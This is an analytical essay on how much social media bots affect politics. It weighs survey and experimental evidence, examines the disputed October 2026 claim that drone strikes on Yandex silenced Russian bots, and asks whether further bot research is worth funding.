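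The results are statistically significant, but this means only that repeated runs of the same simulation agree with each other. Olejnik and colleagues write that their results "do not estimate real-world persuasion", that an AI judge's ratings are not the truth, and that other language models might behave differently. They present the simulation as a way to make assumptions explicit and to rehearse defences, and it seems well suited to both. It can show, for example, that a campaign may change opinions and conversation by different amounts. In the simulation, trust in Russia and support for eating insects rose equally, but civilians wrote roughly three times as many posts about Russia.

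Researchers could test how far to trust such a simulation by running it on an experiment whose result they already know. Velez and colleagues, for instance, found that eight weeks of hidden persuasion had a far smaller effect than one open conversation. If a simulation given only the effect of the open conversation came close to predicting the effect of the hidden persuasion, it would deserve more confidence when applied to an election.

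## What believing in bots does to people

People often wonder whether the stranger they are arguing with online is a bot, and that suspicion can change how they behave even if the stranger is human. The effect could therefore occur on a platform with no bots. It is also easier to study than the effects of bots themselves, because researchers only need to know what people believe, not which accounts are automated. Most opinion models leave it out, since their agents treat every account as genuine.

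### What people think bots are doing

*Social Media Bots Draw Public's Attention and Concern* (Stocking and Sumida, 2018) provides an early baseline from a Pew Research Center survey of 4,581 American adults in the summer of 2018. Of those surveyed, 66% had heard of social media bots, and 16% had heard a lot about them. Among those who had heard of bots, 80% thought people used them mostly for bad purposes and 17% mostly for good ones.

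About 53% of all adults therefore had a bad opinion of bots. Even if everyone who had heard a lot about bots shared that opinion, 37 of those 53 percentage points would come from people who had heard only a little. The survey doesn't show where they got the opinion. Some may have come across a bot, but many had probably just seen the news, which by then included Pew's own estimate of how many links bots had posted.

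In a 2023 experiment by Yan and colleagues at Indiana University, *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, participants overestimated how common bots were and how good they themselves were at spotting them. They also thought other people were more easily influenced by bots than they were themselves. The Ukrainian site Texty summarises the experiment in *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none").

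The first of these findings is the least certain, since nobody knows the true number of bots. Texty also points out that people use "bot" for spammers and fake profiles as well as automated accounts. Someone who counts all of these will give a higher figure than a researcher who counts only automated accounts, and both could be right.

The finding about influence doesn't depend on the true number. Suppose people on average rate their own vulnerability at 3 out of 10 and everyone else's at 5. Both averages describe the same people, so they should match, and at least one must be wrong.

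In the experiment, encountering bots made these misperceptions stronger and increased support for regulating bots. The researchers controlled the encounter, so this is better evidence of causation than a single survey like Pew's. But taking part in a study about bots may make people more suspicious, so encountering a bot without warning could have a smaller effect.

### Seeing bots on the other side

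People's politics are linked to which accounts they suspect of being bots. *Not our kind of crowd!* (2025), in the *British Journal of Social Psychology*, reports two studies of American politics. In a survey of 452 Twitter users, people tended to associate the dangers of bots with their political opponents rather than see bots as a threat to everybody. In an online experiment, 619 people tried to tell human profiles from bot profiles, and their politics explained some of their systematic mistakes. This fits the earlier experiments that Hays and colleagues cited, in which people were more likely to call an account a bot if they disagreed with it.

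The survey shows only an association. The experiment is stronger evidence, because researchers choose which profiles people see and know which of them are bots. But they can't assign people to a party at random, so part of the difference between the parties could come from something else, such as age or where people get their news.

The participants also said they wanted to avoid bots. Doing so can have odd results if they misjudge which accounts are bots. In this invented example, a user sees 110 accounts, suspects her opponents more readily than her allies, and avoids every account she suspects.

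| | Accounts she sees | Accounts she avoids | Accounts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans on her side | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| Humans on the other side | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Bots on her side | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Bots on the other side | 5 | 4 | 1 |

She has avoided twice as many humans as bots, and most of those humans disagreed with her. Three of the four bots she hasn't avoided agree with her. If these bots mainly stir up people who already agree with them, she is still seeing the ones most likely to affect her.

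Some people go further and openly accuse the other account of being a bot. As Texty notes, this lets them dismiss a political opponent's view without considering the argument, though a good argument is still good if a bot makes it. The accused can't easily prove they are human, especially now that bots can hold a conversation.

Suspicion makes more sense when a reader is judging how many people hold a view. In the earlier example of a faked consensus, a reader became far too confident in a claim because one operator ran 10 of the 12 accounts supporting it. But if all 12 supporters are independent people and she dismisses 10 as bots, her confidence drops to 8% when it should be 84%.

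### Whether alarm lowers trust

Chloe Mortenson, Erik Nisbet and Kelly Garrett published the most relevant evidence in *Social Media + Society* in 2026. They studied online misinformation in general, of which bots are only one possible source. CCPP's *New Research Shows Perceptions of Online Misinformation May Undermine Satisfaction with Democracy*, a summary from Nisbet's research centre at Northwestern University, describes two studies of how widespread people believe misinformation is and how much they believe it sways other voters.

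In the first study, people across the US answered a survey eight times around the 2020 presidential election. Those who thought misinformation was more widespread, or more persuasive to others, were less satisfied with how American democracy worked.

This is an association, and the causation could easily run the other way. Both answers could also have a third cause, such as losing an election. Someone whose candidate has just lost is likely to be unhappy with democracy and may also conclude that lies fooled the other side's voters, even if the belief about misinformation has no effect of its own. Questioning the same people repeatedly helps show which answer changed first, but it doesn't rule out a third cause.

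The second study was an experiment during the 2022 midterms. Participants who saw messages about online misinformation were less satisfied with democracy afterwards than a control group who did not see them, so this study does show a causal effect.

Satisfaction with democracy fell whether the message presented misinformation as highly influential or as relatively rare, so simply raising the subject seems to have been enough to lower it. Mortenson and her co-authors recommend that journalists and researchers put the prevalence of misinformation in context and avoid exaggerating its impact. This is good advice for the sake of accuracy, but their experiment gives little reason to think it would protect satisfaction with democracy.

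It is also unclear how much this matters outside a survey. Participants in such experiments usually answer soon after reading the message, and a small drop in satisfaction may fade, as most of the persuasion in the chatbot experiments did. People who hear about bots every week might stay less satisfied, or they might stop paying attention.

People who learn that an operator has deceived many voters have good reason to be less satisfied. A drop in satisfaction is a harm only when it is larger than the facts justify, and measuring the excess would require a good estimate of what the bots had done.

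### The bots that supposedly went quiet

In October 2026 a false belief about bots spread from social media to heads of government within about a day. Ukrainian drones hit a Yandex data centre in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, on 8 October, another in the Kaluga region on 9 October and a third in Vladimir on 11 October. *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence* (Allnutt, 2026) describes serious disruption to taxis, payments, food orders and cloud computing. Many people then concluded from two charts that the strikes had also silenced Russia's social media bots.

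The first was the chart Graphika examined, which came from Cloudflare Radar, a public tool that tracks internet traffic. It showed automated traffic on Yandex's network, mostly search indexing, falling to roughly 0.4% of its recent peak. The figure was correct, but Cloudflare counts any program that sends requests to websites as a "bot". Holnburger (2026) explains in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?* that Cloudflare can hardly measure social bots, and blames the story's spread on confused terms and wishful thinking.

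The second chart was probably invented. Romanyshyn (2026), in *Удари по дата-центрах Яндексу*, traced it to a German user's post on Threads on 11 October. The chart was headed "daily activity over 3 months" and showed falls of 30% and 56%. It did not mention bots or the AfD, and gave no source or method. The user brought up the AfD only later, in a reply. The chart also showed the 56% fall on 13 October at the earliest, two days after the user posted it.

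Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, shared the second chart with the words "if confirmed". His post got more than 3 million views. He later said he should have checked the chart more thoroughly, according to America 2.0's *The Russian Bot Collapse Report* (2026), a page that tracked the claim. On 12 October Zelenskyy told a security conference in Warsaw that social media had less hate and division because there were fewer bots. Lithuania's prime minister wanted more such strikes to protect elections, Vivdych (2026) reported in *Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex’s data centers*.

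Romanyshyn notes that an operator could use Yandex's email to register accounts, its language model to write posts, or its cloud service to run the software. The strikes could have interrupted any of these. But Olejnik (2026), a co-author of the *IO Factory* simulation, points out that troll farms typically hide behind hijacked devices and Western cloud services, which the drones did not hit.

### What the later measurements found

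Most of the later data showed little change. Graphika's count of posts from AfD communities was almost the same. The monitoring company LetsData found that Russia-linked networks had kept their usual weekly rhythm (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*). One network that had spread fake *Die Welt* sites was now promoting a fake Ukrainian news site.

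Cloudflare's *Yandex outage* (2026) concluded that search indexing had stopped but that malicious bots had moved to other networks. 24 Канал's *На людей плювати* (2026), an article from a Ukrainian broadcaster, reported that traffic to social media from Russian addresses fell by 0.6% and that bots' actions on one platform, such as posts and likes, fell by 5.7%. Cloudflare cautioned that it sees only the traffic that passes through its own systems. A Russian operator working through a hijacked computer in France would also be hard to spot with this method.

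24 Канал used these figures to make a new claim, that Russia had restored its bots before services for ordinary people. But operators can move software to another host within hours, while repairing a bombed data centre takes much longer, so the order of recovery is weak evidence of anybody's priorities.

Two Ukrainian studies did find a fall. The research group CAT-UA tracked pro-Kremlin messages on five topics, and messages on three of them fell on both 8 and 11 October (Vivdych 2026, *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?*). This alone is weak evidence, because if each topic is as likely to fall as to rise on any given day, at least three of the five will fall on both days about one time in ten, and more often if the topics tend to move together.

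Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation, a government body, found a much larger change. Texty summarises its report in *На що вплинули удари по дата-центрах російського Яндексу*. The Centre followed suspicious Facebook and Telegram accounts across 26 topics in Ukraine from 6 to 12 October. The number of messages from these accounts fell by 83.6% on 8 October, recovered within days, and fell again by 42.6% on 12 October. It did not fall sharply after the Kaluga strike, which damaged only part of the data centre there.

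A fall of 83.6% is hard to dismiss, and the timing fits an operator who depended on Sasovo and then moved elsewhere. However, the data include only two days before the first strike, too few to show how much these accounts' activity normally varies. The news could also explain part of the fall, if people who usually posted on those 26 topics spent 8 October posting about the drones. On 11 October, when CAT-UA saw its second fall, the Centre's suspicious accounts were posting more than they had on 7 October.

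The strikes may well have briefly interrupted some networks aimed at Ukrainians. That would not support the popular claim that Russian bots had been producing much of the online support for the AfD, Trump and Reform UK.

### What a sound test would have needed

The most common evidence for the claim was that familiar accounts had stopped posting. But if someone knows of 1,000 accounts that each post on nine days out of ten, about 100 of them will be silent on any given day, so anyone looking for silent accounts will find plenty.

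To avoid this, researchers would have needed to list suspected accounts before 8 October, then count the posts from every account on the list for several weeks before and after the strikes. Romanyshyn says that only such account data can settle the question, because posts from a network that depended on Yandex should drop sharply at the time of the strikes. America 2.0 also asks for a comparison with normal weekly swings, evidence that a named operation used Yandex, and data on whether any fall lasted.

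The test would also need a comparison group, such as ordinary users who write about the same topics. Say the suspected accounts posted 10,000 times on the Thursday before the first strike and 6,000 times on the day of the strike, a fall of 40%. If the ordinary users' posts fell by 15%, perhaps because people were talking about the drones instead, the strike's estimated effect is a fall of 25 percentage points. If the gap between the two groups' weekly changes had never exceeded 10 points in the previous two months, chance would be unlikely to explain the result.

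The three strikes allowed a further check on whether the network depended on Yandex. Two data centres shut down completely and one only partly, so a dependent network should have reacted differently to each. The Centre for Countering Disinformation used this reasoning, which is the best part of its study.

Outsiders could not run such a test quickly, though X could have done so within hours. Holnburger notes that applications for platform data under the EU's rules are slow and that platforms often refuse them. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, also found that the evidence did not support the claim and that shrinking access to data makes such claims harder to check.

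Testing Zelenskyy's claim that social media had become less hateful would have required measuring the tone of human users' posts as well as counting posts, however accurately. If the platforms felt calmer to people who had heard that the bots were gone, that belief alone might have been the reason. A survey could have separated the effect of the belief from a real change in tone by comparing people who had heard the story with similar people who had not.

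### Opponents who turn out to be real

DiResta, whom Texty quotes, says the story of a Ukrainian strike silencing fake accounts was popular partly because people are tired of being manipulated. People could also enjoy it as a victory over a common enemy, and it supported the comforting idea that their political opponents aren't real.

Believing that a party's online supporters are bots can badly mislead people. The AfD won about a fifth of the vote in Germany's 2025 federal election, and real people cast those votes. A rival party that attributed the AfD's online support to Russian bots would have little reason to find out what those voters wanted.

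Olejnik sees a different danger in the story that the bots have gone, which is that people will think the threat is over while the operations continue. He thinks the operators may be counting on this complacency before elections. He may be right, but this too is a claim about how a belief affects people, and he offers no measurement of the effect.

### Whether to warn people

If talk of manipulation lowers confidence in democracy, people who warn about bots may do more damage than the bots. The argument is strongest when a bot operation has a small audience and the warning has a large one. Suppose bots reach 1% of voters and lower their trust in the election by 5 points on a 100-point scale, while news reports about the bots reach 60% of voters and lower their trust by 0.5 points. Across all voters, the bots then lower average trust by 0.05 points and the reports lower it by 0.3 points, six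 times as much.

Those numbers are invented, but such a difference in reach can occur. Six popular posts claiming that the bots had vanished got more views than all 123,000 replies combined from the network on X that The Insider described.

Deilmann (2026), however, writing for the German campaign group Campact in *Gekaufte Mehrheit*, argues that silence about bots would leave real operations undisturbed. She concedes that nobody has proved the bots went down, but argues that the danger doesn't depend on it. Thousands of false identities can make a minority look like a majority, which can influence what the media report and which issues parties take up. She cites an AI-generated Iranian network whose fake American accounts gained 80,000 real followers in six months. She would ban only automated accounts that pose as people.

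The 80,000 followers are evidence of exposure and a good reason to find that network, but they don't show that anybody's opinion changed. Deilmann's general warning about a "massive danger" to democracies therefore goes beyond her evidence, and warnings like it might lower readers' confidence in democracy.

A report on a particular network has benefits that a general warning lacks. If it lists the accounts, the platform can remove them, and people who followed them can discount what the accounts posted. A general warning that bots are everywhere gives readers no way to tell a bot from a person, so they will probably suspect people who disagree with them. The 2022 experiment suggests that even a careful report may somewhat reduce readers' confidence in democracy, so it makes sense for researchers to consider how many people an operation has reached before giving it a much larger audience.

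## Whether an uncertain effect justifies the research

After more than fifteen years of work, researchers still can't say how much harm social bots do, and their warnings may also do some harm. Whether the research should continue depends partly on what it has achieved, but mostly on what anyone would do differently with a better estimate of that harm.

### A paper a day

The first study specifically about detecting automated accounts on social networks appeared in January 2010. Ten years later, Cresci (2020) classified 236 detectors in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*. He calculated that more than one new paper would appear every day by 2021 if publications on bots kept increasing at the same rate.

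That projection covers papers that describe bots, detect them or estimate their impact, and Cresci gives no separate figure for the last group. But Cresci and colleagues later wrote that the literature had focused "almost exclusively" on detecting bots and describing their behaviour. This is understandable, because a researcher can train a detector on a public collection of labelled accounts and quickly report its accuracy, whereas to study impact, Eady and his co-authors had to follow the same people through an election campaign.

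Bot operators kept up with all these detectors. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* cites an experiment in which people recognised 91% of older bots but only 24% of newer ones. Platforms had removed 60% of the older bots and 5% of the newer ones.

The same article shows how easily researchers can assume an effect they have rarely measured. Cresci states in the opening paragraph that bots "played a central role" in spreading disinformation before Trump's 2016 victory, but writes a few paragraphs later that scholars disagree on whether bots have much impact.

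### What the research has achieved

Cresci and colleagues reject the view that bot research is useless. Their most direct argument is that it has exposed harmful campaigns. Platforms have used academic detectors to remove large numbers of malicious accounts. Cresci and colleagues also argue that finding some malicious bots is better than finding none. That is true as long as somebody checks the flagged accounts before removing them, because a detector can easily flag more people than bots.

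They also point to governments that acted on the research. In November 2014 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, warned investors about manipulation on social media after studies had described the problem. Bot research also informed the European Union's 2018 and 2022 codes of practice on disinformation, and inquiries by the US Congress and the British Parliament.

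Influencing governments is a benefit of research only when the research is right. In November 2018 the Bundesrat, the upper house of the German parliament, demanded that bots carry labels immediately. Gallwitz and Kreil, writing in Tagesspiegel Background, attribute this to academics' repeated warnings. A month later the German media widely reported a claim by the company Botswatch that bots had posted 28% of the tweets about a UN agreement on migration. Botswatch refused to give details of the bots, citing data privacy. The American warning is a better example of useful research, because investigators can trace manipulation in share prices and trading records.

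The last argument for bot research is that it has produced useful tools and methods. Researchers have used neutral bots to measure political bias on a platform, journalists have used bots to gather and distribute news, and other bots help moderate discussions. The early work on bots also gave researchers a head start when concern about Russian trolls surged in 2016. But a funder who wants a better moderation bot can pay for one directly, so these by-products are a weak reason to fund more research into political bots.

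All of these benefits could exist even if no bot had ever changed a vote. They show that the research was not a waste, but they give little idea of how much more should be done.

### Harm without persuasion

Bots might do harm that voter surveys would never detect. In the interview Jackson and Hendrix published, Linvill said changing what people talk about can be as powerful as changing their minds, because policymakers may mistake the talk for public opinion. His team also tracked the invented stories about Zelenskyy into Google searches.

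The Matryoshka campaign seems to target journalists. Alliance4Europe's *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X* describes how posts before the 2026 Swedish election tagged Swedish, French and German news organisations, apparently to get their attention. In Germany, the campaign made false allegations against little-known state politicians. Such an allegation can harm the politician even if it changes no votes, and a newsroom that investigates it has less time for other work.

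These are good reasons to measure more than votes. But if researchers respond to every null result by proposing another kind of harm, no evidence could count against their work. They can avoid this by choosing an outcome that could show the operation had failed. The Clemson study, for example, measured the share of posts mentioning "Cartier", which could have stayed near zero.

Bots have also changed since the surveys of 2016 and 2017. In July 2026 X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in a campaign against automated replies and fake engagement, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). The older surveys are a poor guide to such bots, and the newer experiments with language models have not settled what effect they have. Bots' growing capability is a reason to measure their effects again, but doing so is expensive because each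 answer may be out of date within a few years.

### A network for hire

Three European elections within a year test whether exposing a network leads anyone to act against it. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the consultancy Trollrensics found more than 550 fake accounts on X, at least 225 traceable to Nigeria. *Persistent Infrastructure and Cross-Border Influence Operations Targeting European Elections on X* (Voltsichina and van der Noordaa, 2026) reports that the accounts published over 23,000 posts, mostly retweets, and promoted the far-right party Forum for Democracy more than any other. They also followed small, very active accounts in large numbers. RTL found 161 accounts whose followers were mostly fake.

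In spring 2026 accounts from the same network turned to Hungary. This time the fake accounts did little except follow people. Trollrensics examined 21 Hungarian accounts that the network followed, whose posts supported Viktor Orbán's government and Russia, and counted 1,770 followers based in Africa and Asia, including 1,040 in Nigeria. Voltsichina and van der Noordaa believe the aim was to make X's ranking software treat the Hungarian accounts as popular and show their posts to more real users.

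The researchers did not test whether this worked. The 1,770 were at most 8% of the 22,082 people and bots who followed the 21 accounts, although the researchers suspect that many apparently American followers were fake too. The largest group of Nigerian followers impersonated Elon Musk, his relatives and other celebrities. Fraudsters also impersonate celebrities and follow strangers to find victims, so the people running some of these accounts may have had no interest in Hungarian politics. Counting similar followers of accounts that opposed Orbán would have helped to settle this. Better evidence of a link between the two elections is that several fake accounts using the name Laurine Hayven had promoted Dutch political posts and were now following Hungarians.

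Foreign accounts were not the main source of manipulation in Hungary. *Four general elections, four information battlegrounds*, by EDMO, a European network that monitors disinformation, describes fake profiles that operated inside the country in close alignment with the government, and foreign operations that reinforced them.

By September 2026 the network had reached Sweden. InternetUA's *Напередодні виборів у Швеції виявили мережу ботів* (2026) ("A bot network found on the eve of Sweden's elections") summarises a report by Alliance4Europe and Trollrensics on 8,505 accounts based in Benin, most of which followed only or almost only Swedish users. The investigators think the network is a commercial service that anyone can hire. Van der Noordaa estimates that it has at least 80,000 accounts, but this figure is extrapolated from research in other countries.

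By then, three rounds of investigation had achieved little. X had restricted, removed or blocked less than 1% of the accounts that the investigators had previously recorded. It had suspended some accounts after the Dutch investigation. The Dutch regulator had left the matter to the European Commission, which confirmed that it was investigating whether X had done enough to protect European elections.

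X does remove some networks. Sunil (2026) reports in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* that in October 2026, before the US midterms, the company suspended 13,000 accounts with alleged links to Iran, China and Russia. It may have doubted the European evidence, or cared less about those elections. Either way, a researcher who exposes a network can't assume that the platform will act.

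The network's effect on voters is also unknown. Lidewij de Vos, who leads Forum for Democracy, told DutchNews.nl that 500 accounts could not have been decisive when half a million people had voted for her party. One account can reach thousands of people, but nobody has shown that these accounts did. HEIO Consortium's *Hybrid Election Integrity Observatory* (2026), the final report of the project that included Trollrensics, concluded that the Dutch election remained "fundamentally free and fair" despite several coordinated networks.

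Sweden's centre-left opposition took a narrow preliminary lead in the election, according to Euronews' *Sweden's election buffeted by suspicious social media accounts* (2026). The lead might have been the same, larger or smaller without the network of suspicious accounts.

Trollrensics has claimed too much before. Euronews (2024) reported that the company's 2024 report for a group of Dutch centre-left politicians stated with "absolute certainty" that a network was influencing public discourse in Germany and France. Coordinated accounts can be strong evidence that somebody tried to influence a debate, but they are much weaker evidence that the attempt succeeded.

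### What an answer would be worth

Some people argue that bots are worth studying because their effects are uncertain. This argument is more useful when it is tied to a decision, because the value of information is how much better a decision is likely to turn out if people answer a question before making it. Uncertainty alone would justify research into almost anything, since there are many possible harms that nobody has measured.

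Suppose there is a 5% chance that bots do harm worth 100 (in millions of euros, say), and a 95% chance that they do none. A remedy would prevent all the harm and costs 10. If the government buys it without any research, the expected result is

0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5,

so a sensible government does nothing. Now suppose a perfect study could reveal the truth first. If the harm isn't real, the government still does nothing. If the harm is real, it buys the remedy and comes out 90 ahead. The study is therefore worth

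0.05 × (100 − 10) = 4.5.

It makes sense to pay up to 4.5 million euros to investigate a harm that probably doesn't exist. The value changes with the probability.

| Chance that the harm is real | Best decision without research | Value of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Do nothing | 0.09 |
| 1% | Do nothing | 0.9 |
| 5% | Do nothing | 4.5 |
| 10% | Either | 9 |
| 50% | Buy the remedy | 5 |
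| 90% | Buy the remedy | 1 |

A study is most valuable when the chance that the harm is real is 10%, because the decision whether to buy the remedy is then closest. At 50%, people are less certain whether the harm is real, but the remedy's expected benefit is so far above its cost of 10 that they should buy it even without a study. The study could then only save them that 10, if it showed that the harm was not real.

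The study is worth nothing if no possible answer would change the decision. For example, a remedy that cost 150 would be a bad purchase even if the harm were certain. De Vos seems to take a similar view of restricting internet freedom, which she told DutchNews.nl would be far worse than foreign influence. Someone who thinks every available remedy is worse than the influence has no practical use for a measurement of it. The study is also worth nothing if the only body able to act ignores the findings. If there is one chance in ten that it will listen, the study's value falls from 4.5 to 0.45.

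Real studies are also sometimes wrong. The next table keeps the 5% chance of harm and assumes that the government acts only when a positive finding makes the remedy worth buying.

| Study | Chance of finding a real harm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance that the harm is real after a positive finding | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% | 4.5 |
| Good | 80% | 5% | 46% | 3.1 |
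| Weak | 50% | 20% | 12% | 0.35 |
| Very weak | 50% | 30% | 8% | 0 |

Even after a positive finding from the very weak study, the chance of real harm is below 10%, so the government should ignore the finding. If the government believes it and buys the remedy, the study has an expected value of −0.6, which is worse than no study. A bot count from an unchecked detector can easily mislead a government in this way.

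Research is most valuable when the government is about to act anyway. If it would buy the remedy despite the expected loss of 5, a perfect answer improves the expected result from −5 to 4.5, so it is worth 9.5. Governments and courts do act on effects that nobody has measured. Romania's Constitutional Court, for example, annulled an election without estimating how many votes the TikTok campaign had changed. *Misinformation Research Continues to be Urgent Science* (2025) cites a finding that roughly 70% of Americans regard misinformation as a major threat. They may be wrong, but politicians will probably respond to them, which makes a reliable answer more valuable.

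A finding that an operation failed can be as useful as a finding that it worked. Between 2019 and 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and accounts that platforms had removed. DiResta, who worked there, writes that the most important finding was sometimes that an ominous-sounding campaign had spent months "yelling into the void".

The research also doesn't have to measure the effect exactly. In the example, the government only needs to know whether the harm is larger than 10. Extra precision can be very expensive. If each survey interview costs €10 and researchers interview everyone twice, detecting a one-point difference in voting would take about 7,800 people in each of two groups and cost about €310,000. Detecting half a point would cost about €1.2 million, and a tenth of a point about €31 million. Paying for the most precise survey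 makes sense only if a decision depends on an effect that small.

The inputs in these examples are invented, and funders have no reliable figure for the chance that bots do serious harm. The calculation is still useful because it requires applicants to name the decision they hope their research will improve.

### Better uses for the money

Gallwitz and Kreil would put the probability of harm very low. In Tagesspiegel Background, they argued that there was no evidence that human-like political bots existed, and warned politicians and funding organisations that the field had lost touch with reality. They had asked several people who warned about bots to name one. Only Tobias Keller, who had estimated how many bots followed German parties, gave examples. All four belonged to German businesses and had nothing to do with politics.

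Part of Gallwitz and Kreil's argument is now out of date. They thought it implausible that a program could join a political discussion and pass as human when chatbots still struggled to make an appointment. Language models have since done this on Reddit, where nobody in the Zurich experiment said they suspected AI. Gallwitz and Kreil are still right that nobody has shown such bots to have a large effect on politics. That is a good reason to reject expensive remedies and to stop funding studies that assume the harm and only count accounts, but a much weaker reason to reject a study of whether the harm is real.

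Other critics accept that manipulation exists but would study different causes of it. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, point to research on politicians and the media, people who seek out false and extreme content, and the platform features that deliver it to them. They want platforms to be accountable for what their heaviest consumers see, and to work with outside researchers on experiments testing how platform design affects those people. Cresci and colleagues partly agree, calling bots only one of many agents that spread false information and warning against studying some too much while neglecting others.

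Social bots may be more worth studying than politicians' false claims, even if bots do less harm, because the value of a study depends partly on what anyone can do with the result. A false claim by a president can reach more people in an evening than most bot networks reach in a year, but a democracy has few acceptable ways to stop a president from saying false things on television. A platform can delete a bot network without silencing anyone, provided it has identified the accounts correctly.

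Research on platform design is a stronger alternative for the funding, because a change to the ranking software could work against bots, trolls and paid followers alike. If X stopped counting followers who had posted only a few times or not at all, many of the fake followers in Hungary would lose whatever influence they had, and nobody would need to know whether software ran them. Many real people hardly ever post either, so the change would also discount some real followers. X could measure this harm by testing the change on a random sample of accounts.

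### The wider dispute over misinformation

Some critics go further and say that people exaggerate the harm of misinformation from every source. In 2023 Sacha Altay, Manon Berriche and Alberto Acerbi published a critique of common misconceptions about misinformation. Cresci and colleagues cite it when they write that researchers generalise too far from their results. They also quote the computer scientist Derek Ruths, who said in 2019 that "research on misinformation has come to resemble the very thing it studies".

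Budak and colleagues show how large numbers can mislead. Posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election. Many journalists repeated this figure, but far fewer mentioned that the posts made up an estimated 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds, or one item in 25,000. At that rate, someone who scrolls past 200 items a day would see one about every four months. Americans think 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation, but according to one study that Budak and colleagues cite, fake news sites make up about 0.1% of Americans' media diet once television is included.

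A small group of people see much more than these averages. In another study cited by Budak and colleagues, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious sites around the 2016 election. Budak and colleagues think harm is most likely among such people, who mostly have strong reasons of their own for seeking out the material.

Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2024) took the opposite view in the same issue of *Nature*. Their article, *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*, called the fight against misinformation "valid, warranted and urgently required". They developed their case in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (2024), arguing that misinformation is fairly common under a reasonably inclusive definition and that it has causal effects on important beliefs and behaviour.

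Both sides could be right about how common misinformation is. Many of the low figures come from counting visits to sites listed as untrustworthy. That method leaves out a misleading headline over an accurate article in a respectable newspaper, which a broader definition might include.

The disagreement about causes is harder to resolve. In *Misinformation is a symptom*, Altay and Mercier (2026) agree that nobody should ignore misinformation and that it shapes which false beliefs people hold, such as that vaccines cause autism. But they doubt that it causes people to refuse vaccines. Someone who already distrusts doctors may use the autism claim to justify a decision she would have made anyway. To test this, researchers would need to know what she would have done without the claim, and bots are hard to study because the same kind of comparison is missing.

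Two of Ecker's co-authors on the *Nature* article, Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, later helped to write a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association. It lists how far misinformation affects real-world behaviour among the significant open questions (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*). This is closer to the critics' position than the title of the *Nature* article suggests.

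If Budak and colleagues are right that misinformation has little effect on most people, bots that spread it probably have little effect on them either. But even if Ecker and colleagues are right that it is harmful, bots could still matter very little, because politicians, broadcasters and ordinary users might be doing nearly all the damage. Evidence that misinformation is harmful is therefore only a weak argument for studying bots in particular.

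Exaggerating the harm can also do damage. Adams et al. (2023), in *(Why) Is Misinformation a Problem?*, consider how efforts against misinformation harm the established norms of liberal democracy. Some governments have used the issue as an excuse for repression. *Misinformed about misinformation*, an editorial in Harvard's journal on the subject, reports that authorities have arrested or imprisoned more than 120 journalists under misinformation laws since 2016. Any assessment of a remedy should include harms like these, and a remedy that does more harm needs better evidence to justify it.

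### Less detection, more measurement

A middle position is to keep studying bots but shift the work towards measuring the extent of inauthentic coordination, which Cresci recommended in 2020 instead of trying to classify individual accounts. It hardly matters to an election whether software or badly paid people run the accounts in Benin, and measuring coordination would spare researchers many arguments about whether a particular account is automated.

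Coordination is evidence that people tried to influence a debate, but it doesn't show whether they succeeded. Researchers who switch from counting bots to counting coordinated accounts could spend another decade improving their counts without learning whether anyone changed their mind. For example, the reports on the network for hire describe in great detail who followed whom, but not whether any more Hungarians or Swedes saw a post as a result.

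More of the money should therefore go to studies of impact, which will sometimes need detection. Eady and his co-authors could search people's feeds for Russian trolls only because Twitter had already identified the accounts. Paying for detection makes sense when a planned impact study depends on it, for example because the study needs a list of suspected accounts before a campaign begins. A funder should judge each proposal by what it would add, and after 236 detectors, another general-purpose one is unlikely to change any decision.

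This position seems the most reasonable. Its supporters accept the critics' point that the effect is unproven, and want to spend the money on finding out whether it exists instead of on more figures that assume it does.

### A harder time to do the research

Studies of impact need the kind of data that platforms have stopped sharing. Voltsichina and van der Noordaa complain that X has also limited what outsiders can see about a post's likes, which investigators had used to trace coordinated networks. They point out that this change does nothing to stop the people who run those networks.

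The work used to be much quicker, according to DiResta. Twitter gave outside researchers the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks on 26 October 2022, and her team and the Atlantic Council published their analysis on 1 November, a week before the US midterms. Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, the day after it released the data. DiResta calls X's August 2026 announcement about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts its first public takedown in years.

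Political attacks have made this research riskier in the United States. Republicans accused DiResta's research partnership of helping the State Department's Global Engagement Center censor Americans during the 2020 election. She replies that the centre sent 15 relevant tips, her team thought nine were worth passing to a platform, and none included a request to censor anything. She is defending her own work, but the documents are public. The government has since closed the centre. *Misinformed about misinformation* reports that academic institutions have also closed after lawsuits against universities and researchers who studied misinformation.

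OSoMe is the Indiana University observatory where Botometer's developers worked. Its *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) describes growing barriers to data, a difficult funding environment and researchers being targeted for their work. The Knight Foundation, an American charity, still supports the observatory, and its recent research subjects include AI-driven manipulation and the effects of platforms' own interventions.

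These obstacles leave researchers with less data, so the same money buys a weaker study, and a weak enough study is worth nothing. But they also leave fewer researchers studying the subject, so a good study is less likely to repeat what somebody else has already found. Access to platform records would help more than a larger budget, because X could use its own logs to find out who saw a network's posts for far less than the €31 million that a sufficiently precise survey might cost.
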